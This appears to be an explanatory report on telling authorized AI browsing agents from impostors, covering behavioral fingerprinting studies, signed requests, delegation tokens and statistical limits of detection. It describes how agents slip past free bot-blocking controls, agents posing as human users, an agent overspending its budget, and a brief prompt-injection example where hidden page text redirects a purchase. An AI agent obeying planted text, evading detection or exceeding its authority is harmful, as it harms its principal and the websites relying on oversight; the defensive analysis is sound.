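# Telling authorized AI agents from impostors: behavioral fingerprints, signed identity and delegated authority

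## What has to be told apart when the delegate and the impostor are both capable AI agents?

An AI browsing agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites on a person's behalf. It reads pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms and, if the person lets it, pays. The principal is the person or organization that sets the task, and a delegate agent is one that the principal has authorized to do a stated task. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a product. The relying party is the website or service that has to accept or refuse each request. An impostor is an agent that acts as if it had an identity or authority it lacks. Anyone can rent or download the software that runs delegate agents, so an impostor may be just as capable and may even be the same product.

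Web traffic from AI agents that click and type grew by 7,851% in a year, according to a count by the security firm HUMAN reported in Fortune (2026), though crawlers that gather training data still made up about two thirds of all AI-driven traffic. Most online services aren't designed for these agents. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that solicitors, carers and accountants have long acted for other people, but through specialist routes. Ordinary online forms are designed as if whoever is using the account is also the person making the request.

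### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent consists of a language model, a browser, and a harness, the software that connects the two. If the task is to find a train, the harness captures the current page and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model returns an action, such as clicking the search button. The harness carries out the action in the browser and sends the resulting page back to the model, and this repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls this a perception-action loop. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) adds that a system prompt steers the model throughout, and that the actions pass through automation tools such as Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code.

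Some harnesses send the model screenshots. Others send the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured record of everything on the page, or its accessibility tree, the roles and labels that screen readers use. The choice affects how the agent moves around the page. In an example from Kang and colleagues, an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to a button below the visible part of the page before choosing it, while one that works from the DOM may choose it straight away. Behavioral fingerprinting, which recognizes visitors by how they type, scroll and point, relies on such differences.

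Models and harnesses can also be combined in different ways. Browser Use, an open-source harness, works with many models (*GapLeak*, 2026), and Kang and colleagues ran a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, in Browser Use and two other harnesses. Identifying a visiting agent therefore means identifying both the product and the model, because one does not determine the other.

The browser can run in a data center or on the user's own machine, and OpenAI's ChatGPT offers both. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome and any constraints, approves access to the website if ChatGPT asks, and signs in through a secure form if the site requires it. The model does not see the password, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, and the cloud browser keeps cookies, the small pieces of data that let a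 site recognize a returning visitor, so that the session can continue later. On the user's own machine, ChatGPT works through a Chrome extension that, according to OpenAI, uses the person's existing profile, cookies and signed-in sessions. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that ChatGPT can now act in tabs the user already has open. Google's auto browse feature for Chrome also uses a browser on the user's machine, but streams page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them, according to TechSpot.

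The difference between cloud and local agents matters to a relying party because a cloud agent's requests come from its operator's machines, while a local agent's requests come over the user's own internet connection, with the user's own cookies.

### Ana's train ticket

Ana tells her agent to buy one train ticket by Friday for at most €150. She signs the agent in to her account with the rail company, where her card is saved.

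A thief has Ana's password for the same rail site. He subscribes to the same agent product, running on the same model. He signs his agent in to Ana's account and tells it to buy a ticket with her saved card.

The two visits look nearly alike to the rail company. Both use the same harness, come from the same operator and have a valid login to Ana's account. They differ in who typed the instruction, but that happened in a chat window the rail company cannot see. The company may notice a passenger name that is not Ana's or an unfamiliar email address for the ticket. These are good grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove who gave the order, because people also buy tickets for their relatives.

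### Four questions

A relying party that wants to "verify the agent" may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Machine: is the visitor a human or a program?
2. Product: which agent product is it, and which model does it run on?
3. Authority: who authorized it, and to do what?
4. Conduct: is it acting well or badly?

The literature on delegation already draws some of these distinctions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, require that a third party be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. They also separate authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which fixes what that person may do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that knowing which software is making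 a request tells her "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Conversely, she notes, an agent could prove its authority without revealing who gave it. She also distinguishes a piece of software from a particular running instance of it, a distinction Ana needs because her agent and the thief's are two instances of the same product.

An agent's conduct is also separate from its authority. The thief's agent may read the fare conditions, put no strain on the server and buy a single ticket for €90. Ana's agent, with full authority, may misread the calendar and book the wrong day. A site that watches only for bad behavior would then stop Ana's agent and let the thief's through.

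### Four kinds of impostor

Different impostors give a false answer to different questions. The table sets them beside Ana's agent as she intended it to work.

| Visitor to the rail site | Is it a machine? | Is it the product it appears to be? | Did Ana authorize this purchase? | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent, within its limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | (no impostor) |
| A script that sends the agent's name | Yes | No | No | Product |
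| The thief's copy of the genuine agent | Yes | Yes | No | Authority |
| An agent that passes as a person | Yes, but it looks human | No | Perhaps | Machine |
| Ana's agent, after it pays €220 or falls under someone else's control | Yes | Yes | Not this one | Conduct |

Impostors often use a trusted program's name, and they do not need a language model to do it. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, counted 16.4 million requests in February 2026 that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. Both names belong to programs that fetch pages and do not shop, so the figures are weak evidence of how common fake shopping agents are.

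A thief who uses the genuine product is a harder case, because every statement about his software is true. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, lists ChatGPT agent's access as "intermediary" in its bot directory, meaning that end users can control it (*Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*). Knowing that a request came from OpenAI's service therefore doesn't show which customer is behind it. The thief also needs Ana's login or card details, which agents may make easier to get. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reported a warning from a coalition of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details.

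An agent that passes as a person may well be doing what its principal wants. PPC Land (2026) noted that Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over agents that allegedly posed as human users, and that the case has reached a US federal appeals court. An agent can also pass as a person without deceit, since one in Ana's own browser may send the rail company the same cookies, account identity and device signals that Ana would. Loosemore concludes that a service should treat a valid session as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. Whether such an agent counts as an impostor depends on whether it claims to be human or the site's rules require a human.

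The last kind begins as a true delegate. Flanagan's example is an agent that books a trip and exceeds her budget. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that users are responsible for Gemini's actions, but this gives the relying party no way to detect the mistake. An agent can also lose its authority when Friday passes or when Ana cancels the errand on Wednesday. In prompt injection, text planted in a page makes the agent follow someone other than its principal. For example, a timetable might contain a hidden instruction to buy a ticket for a stranger.

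A relying party can catch more of this when it can check the agent's limits itself. If the rail company receives Ana's €150 ceiling in a form it can check, it can refuse a €220 fare, and the question is then about the agent's authority rather than its conduct. But if the ceiling exists only in her chat, the company has no reason to think €220 is wrong. South and colleagues complain that, in present practice, a user can restrict an agent through its prompt, but the service at the other end never learns of the restriction.

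### Why names and addresses no longer suffice

Websites have mostly identified automated visitors by the user-agent string and the IP address. *Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes both methods as widely used but deficient.

The user-agent string is a line of text in each web request. According to MDN's *User-Agent*, it lets a server identify the requesting application, its version and its operating system. The visitor's own software writes the string and can put any name in it. In August 2026 GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, reported scanners at 824 addresses that were using the names of well-known AI crawlers while searching for passwords and cloud keys. The string they used for ClaudeBot, the crawler of the AI company Anthropic, was identical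 to the real one. When DataDome visited 698,214 websites with a forged assistant name, 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it, according to PPC Land.

The user-agent string often doesn't help identify a browsing agent, even when it is accurate. Wang and colleagues observe that many of these agents drive an ordinary Chromium browser (the open-source base of Chrome) and send the same generic text as millions of people. They may do so for a practical reason, since some sites use the string to decide how to display a page.

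An IP address is harder to fake, and checking it has worked better. Operators publish the address ranges of their crawlers, and when GreyNoise compared the 824 addresses with those lists, none matched. Google also publishes ranges for its user-triggered agents. The check works for a crawler that uses fixed addresses, but less well for a service on rented cloud machines. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that the cloud platform owns those addresses and little ties them to the company renting them. Lists also become outdated. PPC Land reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses for its crawler in one update, so any site that kept the old list was missing two thirds of the pool. An agent in Ana's own browser uses her home address, which isn't on any list.

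The thief using the cloud version of Ana's agent doesn't need to forge anything, because his requests already carry the right name and come from the right addresses.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

Cryptography can give an agent a name that others cannot copy. The name is based on a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps one private and makes the other public. The agent's operator might keep the private key on its servers and post the public key on its website.

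The owner of a private key computes a digital signature from that key and a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the operator signs a request to the rail company, the company can confirm that the holder of the operator's private key signed it. The check fails if any signed part has been changed. DataDome's *Signed, Sealed, and Delivered* describes a fraudster who writes ChatGPT's name into a request but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. OpenAI already signs its cloud browser's requests this way under a draft internet standard named Web Bot Auth, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

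In a replay, someone copies a genuine signed message and sends it again. A thief who records the signed request for Ana's ticket could resend it to order a second one. The signature's coverage determines what he can do with the copy. In the scheme that Meunier and Major describe, a signature that covers only the website's name is valid for any page and any content on that site until it expires, which they recommend be within 24 hours. One remedy is a nonce, a random value that the site accepts only once.

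Tokens are credentials that software presents in place of a password. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. The cookie that keeps Ana signed in is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it from her laptop can enter her account without her password. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, an earlier design document, warn that a site saves computation by checking one signature and then issuing a cookie, but risks the cookie being stolen and replayed for as long as the session lasts. A key-bound token works only together with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. If Ana's token names her agent's public key, a thief who copies the token cannot use it, because he cannot sign with the matching private key.

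That protection depends on whose key it is. An operator that signs for all its customers with one key will sign the thief's requests as well as Ana's. A credential can distinguish them only if it records something about Ana's decision, which delegation tokens are meant to do.

### How to read a detector's score

A signature check passes or fails, but a behavioral detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a visit counts as suspicious. Suppose the rail company receives 10,000 visits from agents in a month, 100 of them from thieves. The detector flags 90 of the thieves' visits and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones.

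- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of impostors that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest visitors that it flags by mistake: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged visits that really are impostors: 90 of 585, or about 15%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.26.
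- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen impostor gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest visitor. A coin toss gives 0.5. At 0.9, a thief's visit would outscore an honest one nine times in ten.

If thieves send half of the 10,000 visits and the detector stays the same, the true and false positive rates remain at 90% and 5%, but precision rises to about 95% and F1 to 0.92 because the mix of visitors has changed. AUROC does not depend on the mix, but it covers every possible threshold, including ones that no shop would use because they turn away half its customers.

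An F1 score measured in a laboratory therefore depends on the mix of runs tested there. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 runs from each of seven agents and 546 from human volunteers. Those proportions suit a comparison of agents with one another and with people, but a rail company could not use the resulting score to work out how many of the customers it turned away were thieves.

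## How well can today's AI agents be recognized by how they behave?

When agents don't try to hide, researchers can recognize them from their behavior with near-perfect scores. The most thorough demonstration is FP-Agent, a classifier that Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, published in May 2026. It learned from labeled examples to tell seven agents apart from one another and from human visitors. It made almost no mistakes, but its accuracy dropped a good deal on a task missing from its training data.

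### The FP-Agent experiment

Wang and colleagues built a website that records what each visitor's browser reports about itself, along with every key press, scroll and pointer movement. They sent seven agents to it. Five ran on the researchers' own computers: the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in the cloud.

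The agents had three tasks. One was to book a flight from San Francisco to New York, which involved a long form, a date picker and several drop-down menus. Another was to search a shop for keyboards, filter the results to those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. The last was to read a forum thread about favorite chatbots and post a summary as a reply. Each agent supplied 1,000 runs. The 546 human sessions came from 56 undergraduates, who did the same tasks on their own computers for extra course credit.

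The researchers described each session with 418 browser features, such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, and 50 behavioral features, which cover typing, scrolling and pointer movement. They trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, to classify each session as human or as one of the seven agents. F1 here is an average of the scores for these eight classes.

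Behavior alone gave an F1 of 0.9994. Browser features alone gave 0.82, and the two together gave 1.0.

Browser features did worse because different agents can run on the same machine. On the researchers' Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude produced identical browser features. Atlas had produced that combination most often in the training data, so the classifier labeled every such session Atlas. The cloud agents were easier to recognize by their browsers because their operators' servers have quirks. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Manus usually reported no fonts at all.

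### Where the signals come from

A browser passes a visitor's input to the web page as a series of events. Pressing a key produces one event, releasing it produces another, and moving the mouse produces a stream of position events. A person produces all of these by hand, while an agent's harness generates them in software and often sends only the few it needs for the task.

Typing shows the difference clearly. The table gives the average timings that Wang and colleagues measured, in milliseconds.

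| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Gap between keys | Time a key stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Paste event sent by software | – | – |
| Comet | Paste event sent by software | – | 3 (shortcut keys only) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 67 (shortcut keys only) |
| Claude | Sets the text directly; types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 53 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10 |
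| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters and sets the rest directly | 9.5 | 11 |
| Students | Type | 120 | 97 |

The students also typed far less regularly than the agents. The gap between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one, which FP-Agent's features do not record.

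Some of these numbers come from the agents' source code. Skyvern's developers set a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys, and the website measured 9.5. Browser Use's code sets a delay of 18 milliseconds, but the website measured 5.3. Wang and colleagues think the browser delays keyboard events and then processes them in bursts. The habits can also be hard for a user to change. The instructions for the forum task were for every agent to type its reply rather than paste it, but only Claude switched from its usual method. ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

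Agents can be recognized just as well by how they move the pointer. A person moves the mouse along a slightly curved path, and the page receives positions along the way. The agents in this experiment sent only one position event, at the target, immediately before pressing and releasing the mouse button, so the pointer appeared to jump from one button on the page to the next. The range of curvature in pointer movements was the second most useful feature in the combined classifier, after the presence of a paste event.

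All seven agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tended to bring an element into view instantly, which suggests that they read the page's DOM. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down in several short bursts, which fits an agent that works from screenshots. Browser Use did both. The students generally scrolled for longer and less evenly than the agents, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students.

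Use of the delete key was a poor sign that a user was human, because the agents Skyvern and Manus pressed it about as often as the students did. The students were presumably correcting mistakes. Skyvern often typed a phrase, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because its model had proposed several versions. Manus pressed delete before filling in a field.

These patterns depend little on how the language model reasons. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested this more directly at the Technical University of Munich, using 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. They expected an agent to pause while the model works and then act in a burst, and they designed four features to capture this rhythm. When they removed features one at a time, keeping only what the classifier needed to catch every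 agent, all four dropped out. The two features that remained, the rate of pointer events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down, both depend on how Playwright produces events.

Choudhary and colleagues' human data came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Those people neither typed nor scrolled, so a classifier could have learned that anyone who types is an agent. When the researchers repeated the test with only the features that both kinds of session contain, F1 for agents stayed at 1.0. This addresses the difference in tasks, but leaves open whether some of the separation came from recording the people and the agents in different experiments.

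How widely the results apply depends on where the signals come from. Many agents use Playwright or a similar tool, so even an unfamiliar agent may click in a way that no person does. For the same reason, two products with the same harness may be hard to tell apart, although *Known By Their Actions* (2026) looks at recognizing the model inside a single harness. A developer can also change a typing delay in an ordinary software update, without meaning to fool anyone.

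### New tasks, new machines and new agents

Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third. This test is closer to what a rail company would face, since its booking pages would not be in anyone's training data.

| Features | All tasks in training | Forum left out | Shopping left out | Flights left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
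| Behavior and browser | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When flights were left out of training, the behavioral classifier recognized on average only 70% of the sessions in each class. Some loss was expected because the researchers had chosen tasks that call for partly different kinds of interaction. For example, a form with many fields produces more typing events than a search box, whoever fills it in. Claude is a special case because it typed only in the forum task, where the prompt told it to, so a classifier trained on the other two tasks has no example of Claude typing.

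The combined classifier held up much better on new tasks, but this result depends on the machines in the experiment. Browser features do not change with the task, and the researchers found that those of local agents mostly followed the computers they ran on. Atlas, for instance, ran only on macOS and had the same browser fingerprint in all 1,000 runs. The combined scores therefore measure how well the classifier recognizes agents doing a new task on machines it has already seen. That may be realistic for ChatGPT Agent, since every website sees the same kind of cloud server until OpenAI changes it. It is not realistic for Claude in Ana's browser, because the browser features would be those of her laptop, which no classifier has in its training data.

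Information from the network connection can supply some of what browser features lack. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents, older automation tools and human visitors to their own test sites. Across 1,383 visits, they could distinguish every agent from people and from the other agents without using behavior. They combined browser features with request headers, IP addresses and the message that opens an encrypted connection, whose format depends on the visitor's software. ChatGPT Agent's opening message was unique in their data, but the Claude extension's messages matched those of a person using the same version of Chrome, because the extension runs inside Chrome. Fayolle and colleagues used the same two laptops for the human visits and the local agents, so their study, too, covers a narrow range of machines.

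FP-Agent is also a closed-set system, meaning it must choose one of its eight classes. It would label an agent released last week as one of the seven older agents or as a human. Wang and colleagues say that FP-Agent cannot recognize an unseen agent as a new class, though they think the broad differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents. Training a detector on other kinds of automation doesn't reliably prepare it for AI agents. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to distinguish humans from simulated bots, then tested them on Claude's sessions. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of those sessions as human. The mistakes disappeared once the researchers added a class for agents and trained the detectors on examples of agent sessions.

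The human data in FP-Agent is also narrow because it comes from undergraduates, who type quickly and have used websites all their lives. An 80-year-old customer who pastes her address from a note, or a blind customer using a keyboard and a screen reader, might produce few of the pointer movements that marked the students as human. The experiment cannot show how often a site would mistake such people for agents, an error that could do a rail company more harm than failing to detect an agent.

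The time needed to recognize an agent is a smaller problem. The researchers gave the classifier only the first few seconds of each session, then gradually more. Accuracy stopped improving after about one minute with the combined features and about three minutes with behavior alone. That is probably soon enough for a shop that only needs to decide at the payment page, but it is too late for a publisher that wants to keep agents off its front page.

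### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also tested two free Cloudflare controls that website owners can already use: AI Crawl Control, which blocks particular AI crawlers and assistants, and Block AI Bots, which blocks AI crawlers as a group. They switched on both and had the seven agents repeat the three tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished all three tasks.

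Cloudflare blocked some requests linked to Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent. For Claude and Comet, the blocked requests came from the companies' servers, and the agent in the local browser kept running without interruption. Cloudflare also blocked Manus. The researchers suspect it did so because Manus identified itself, since Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots.

FP-Agent's seven out of seven is hard to compare with Cloudflare's one out of seven because the two systems were doing different jobs. FP-Agent had been trained on the same agents and the same website. Cloudflare's free controls look mainly for crawlers with known names, and they have to work on millions of sites without annoying human visitors.

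Fayolle and colleagues found a similar weakness in the free controls, so it does seem to be real. They combined Block AI Bots with Bot Fight Mode, another free Cloudflare tool. ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern, the Claude extension and Browser Use in its normal mode all got through. So did cURL, a simple download program that identifies itself by name. The researchers concluded from their logs that Bot Fight Mode acts only on traffic from known data centers, and their cURL requests came from a university. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, stopped ChatGPT Agent but not the Claude extension.

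In July 2026, two months after FP-Agent appeared, Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced a script that watches a visitor's behavior throughout a session and updates the bot score as it changes. Its signals include mouse movements and keyboard timing, according to InfoQ (2026), so they overlap with FP-Agent's. The July notice says the script will roll out to all customers, while Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes it as a feature of Enterprise Bot Management. Neither of the two experiments tested Precursor, so their results for the free controls don't show how well Cloudflare's best detection works.

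### A second study, with 100% accuracy

Kang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a paper on their system, MARK, in June 2026 and revised it in November. In the revised version, they report 100% accuracy in identifying six agents, human visitors and three traditional crawlers. The six agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

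Each agent visited seven short pages in a fixed order and performed one ordinary task on each, such as entering an email address and pressing a button. The researchers extracted four groups of features from these visits: the timing of requests, the set-up of the encrypted connection, the request headers, and behavior on the page. They trained an Extra Trees classifier, which combines many randomized decision trees, on each group separately and then on all four together.

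The 100% came from request timing alone. Behavior gave an F1 of 0.875, headers 0.799 and connection set-up 0.725. Combining all four groups gave 0.971, but only for the agents and humans, because the crawlers do not run the script that records behavior. Oddly, the nine timing features did better alone than in this combination.

One possible reason is how the researchers calculated the timing features. They computed one measure, how much an agent's request rate varies, after pooling all of that agent's runs. If the classifier received this number, every run of an agent carried the same value, including the run kept back for testing, and the classifier could have identified the agent by that value. This is a serious possibility because the paper lists the measure with the other timing features, but the description does not settle whether the classifier received it.

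The sample was small, with only 30 runs per agent. In each round of testing, the researchers trained on 29 of an agent's runs and tested on the one left over. A classifier that misnamed an agent in 5% of its runs would still get all 30 right about one time in five. The test run also used the same prompt, website and order of pages as the training runs, so the test measured how consistently an agent repeats itself. Wang and colleagues' test with a missing task is a better guide to how a classifier would do on somebody else's website, and MARK has not been tested that way.

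All 30 human participants used the same laptop, which the authors owned. This kept the participants' own network addresses out of the records, but it also means that the connection and header features could reflect the laptop as easily as the person. Some of the behavioral features are also specific to the test site. For example, the features include which pages each visitor opened, and the Claude, Gemini and Skyvern agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, a clue that would not be available on a shop's website.

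Still, MARK's results give a good reason to watch behavior. The Claude and Gemini agents were almost impossible to tell apart by their network traffic, and the classifier scored an F1 of zero on Gemini when it used only connection features. Behavior separated the two easily, with an F1 of 1.0 for Claude and 0.967 for Gemini, which typed more than any other agent. The method did less well on Browser Use, at 0.721, and on OpenAI's agent, at 0.621, whose behavior varied a lot from run to run.

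Kang and colleagues (MARK) and Wang and colleagues (FP-Agent) also got different results for Skyvern. In MARK's data, Skyvern had by far the longest pointer paths of the six agents and looked the most human. In FP-Agent's data, its pointer jumped to each target, as the other agents' pointers did. The two teams may have tested different versions. They also measured different things. Kang and colleagues added up the distance the pointer covered, so a series of long jumps could count as a long path. A site that learned to recognize Skyvern from one dataset might well miss it in the other.

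MARK can give a provisional answer after three requests. By then, the combined features reached an F1 of just over 0.6, mostly thanks to headers and connection set-up. Timing was nearly useless because three requests are too few to establish a rhythm. Kang and colleagues suggest placing a harmless page before the valuable content so that the site can collect more evidence before deciding what to show. An F1 of 0.6 might be good enough for choosing which visitors to watch more closely, but a shop that refused customers on that basis would make many mistakes.

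### What the class labels were

A classifier can only output the labels it was trained on. FP-Agent's eight labels were seven product names and "human". MARK's labels were the names of six agents and three crawlers, plus "human". Choudhary and colleagues used "human", "bot" and "agent". Classifiers trained on these labels can indicate whether a visitor is a machine and, in FP-Agent and MARK, which product it is.

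None of the labels described what an agent was permitted to do. The researchers ran the agents themselves and gave them their instructions, so the data include no agent acting for someone who had no right to send it.

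## Can behavior show whether an agent was authorized?

If a delegate and an impostor run the same product on the same task, their behavior cannot show which of them had permission. But many impostors behave differently from delegates, and a site can catch some of them. Behavior helps more when the two groups' visits differ more, and that difference can be measured statistically.

### Why permission leaves no mark of its own

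*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* treats authorization as something a user grants to an agent and a service can verify. In the train ticket example, authorization is a relation between Ana and one agent, covering one purchase and lasting until Friday. The rail company has a trace of the visit: its requests, key presses, pointer events, timings and form entries. The argument that this trace does not contain the authorization has four steps.

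1. The trace depends on the model, the harness, the browser, the website, the account and the instruction.
2. Ana's permission can affect the trace only through those things. An agent does not type differently because the person instructing it had the right to do so.
3. If Ana's agent and the thief's agent have all of those things in common, their traces have the same probability distribution. Whatever one agent does in 3% of its runs, the other does in 3% of its runs.
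4. A classifier computes its score from the trace, so the scores have the same distribution too. A threshold that flags 5% of the thieves' visits will also flag 5% of the delegates' visits.

The third step exactly describes one ordinary case, although it may look like an idealization because the thief is not Ana and probably wants something different. Ana cancels the errand on Wednesday, but the message doesn't reach her agent, and the agent buys the ticket on Thursday. The model, the laptop, the cookies, the account and the instruction are the same as in an authorized purchase. Only Ana's decision has changed, and the rail company could not detect that change even if it recorded every event of the visit.

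Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, similarly argues that an agent exploring a company network for useful services does much the same as an intruder looking for a way in. "The difference is authorization," the blog says, and nobody can tell the two apart without a system that enforces and logs the delegation.

Delegation also hides a person's browsing habits from websites. Those habits can identify her, and if she is the account holder, the question of authority is mostly settled. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on 150,000 users over two years, which found that browsing behavior was highly distinctive and changed only slowly. A stranger using Ana's account by hand might therefore behave noticeably differently from her. But the thief has the same harness as Ana, so when both send agents, the rail company receives that harness's typing and pointer movements instead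 of theirs. Kang and colleagues could tell apart three harnesses that ran on one model, so much of what their classifier recognized must come from the harness.

The person still supplies the instruction, which determines where to travel, when and in whose name. If thieves tend to give different instructions from customers, the third step fails, and a classifier can use that difference as evidence.

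### How much a difference in behavior can help

Suppose 12% of thieves' agents enter a new email address for the ticket, while only 2% of delegates' agents do, a gap of 10 percentage points. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest such gap for any set of traces. If nothing in the visits separates thieves from delegates better than the email address, TV is 0.1. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no trace could come from both groups.

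Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to work out the best score that any detector of AI-written text could reach. They point out that the result holds for any two distributions, so it applies to website visits as well:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts with the visits that score above the threshold. They are a set of traces, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The true positive rate also cannot exceed 1. A curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate therefore cannot rise above either limit, so the area under it is at most the area under those limits, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

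*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that when the two groups are equally common, the smallest average error any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the same distance. The table combines the two results.

| TV | Smallest average error | AUROC of the best possible detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.55 to 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

The upper figure in each range comes from the formula. The lower figure is 1/2 + TV/2, which a detector can always reach by using the single best rule. For example, a rail company whose only rule was to flag every new email address would have an AUROC of 0.55.

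With a TV of 0.1, judging a single visit by its behavior is barely better than tossing a coin. A TV of 0.5 would be useful for choosing which purchases to check, but even the best detector would still get a quarter of the visits wrong. More training data or a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to these limits but not past them because, as Schnell explains, the overlap is a property of the data, not the classifier.

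The near-perfect scores that Wang and colleagues reported mean that the TV between different products was close to 1 on the tasks in their training data. They don't measure the TV between two customers of the same product, which is unlikely to be one fixed number. Schnell notes that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild and a mathematician write differently. The same is true of delegates. Ana's agent buys one ticket, while another customer's agent may buy forty for an office outing. A detector that separates one group of thieves from one group of customers may therefore do badly with other groups.

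### What a thousand sessions add

These limits apply to a single observation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has many. Their example is a social media account. One post may not reveal whether a bot wrote it, but a few hundred posts from the same account may. If an actor supplies n independent samples, the TV between the two kinds of collection is at least

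1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2)

where the TV inside the formula is the distance for one sample.

In the email example, a thief's agent would enter a new address about 120 times over 1,000 sessions, and a delegate's agent about 20 times. The rail company can count the new addresses and flag any actor with more than 70, the midpoint. Chance will sometimes put an actor on the wrong side of that threshold, and the exponential term limits how often. For a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 sessions, the formula gives at least 0.987, which guarantees an AUROC above 0.99 for judging the actor.

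The number of sessions needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Forty sessions are enough to reach the same 0.987 if the TV is 0.5, but it takes 100,000 if the TV is 0.01. If the TV is 0, no number of sessions is enough, as Chakraborty and colleagues note. When there is a difference, more text can improve detection considerably. In one of their text experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

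A rail company has trouble telling which sessions belong together. The thief buys one ticket with Ana's password, so the company has only one session of his to examine (n = 1). That session is mixed in with Ana's own if the company groups sessions by account, or with those of every other customer using the same cloud service if it groups them by where they come from. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem as intermediaries that "strip user visibility".

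One remedy would be an identifier for the customer behind the agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites using Cloudflare can now act on a Hashed User ID, which lets them block one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking everyone else. The rail company could then notice that one customer of the agent product had signed in to 300 passengers' accounts. If the ID stays the same between visits, the company could also notice an unfamiliar ID on Ana's account. That would be a good warning even when n is 1, but it would come from a supplied identifier, not from the agent's behavior.

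The formula also assumes that an actor's sessions are independent, but a thief's usually aren't. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples and found that a detector needs more of them. In the worst case, extra sessions add nothing. The 12% in the example might mean that every thief uses a new address now and then, but it might equally mean that 12 thieves in 100 always do and the rest never do. A thousand sessions would then quickly expose those 12 but wouldn't help detect the others.

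### Where impostors do leave traces

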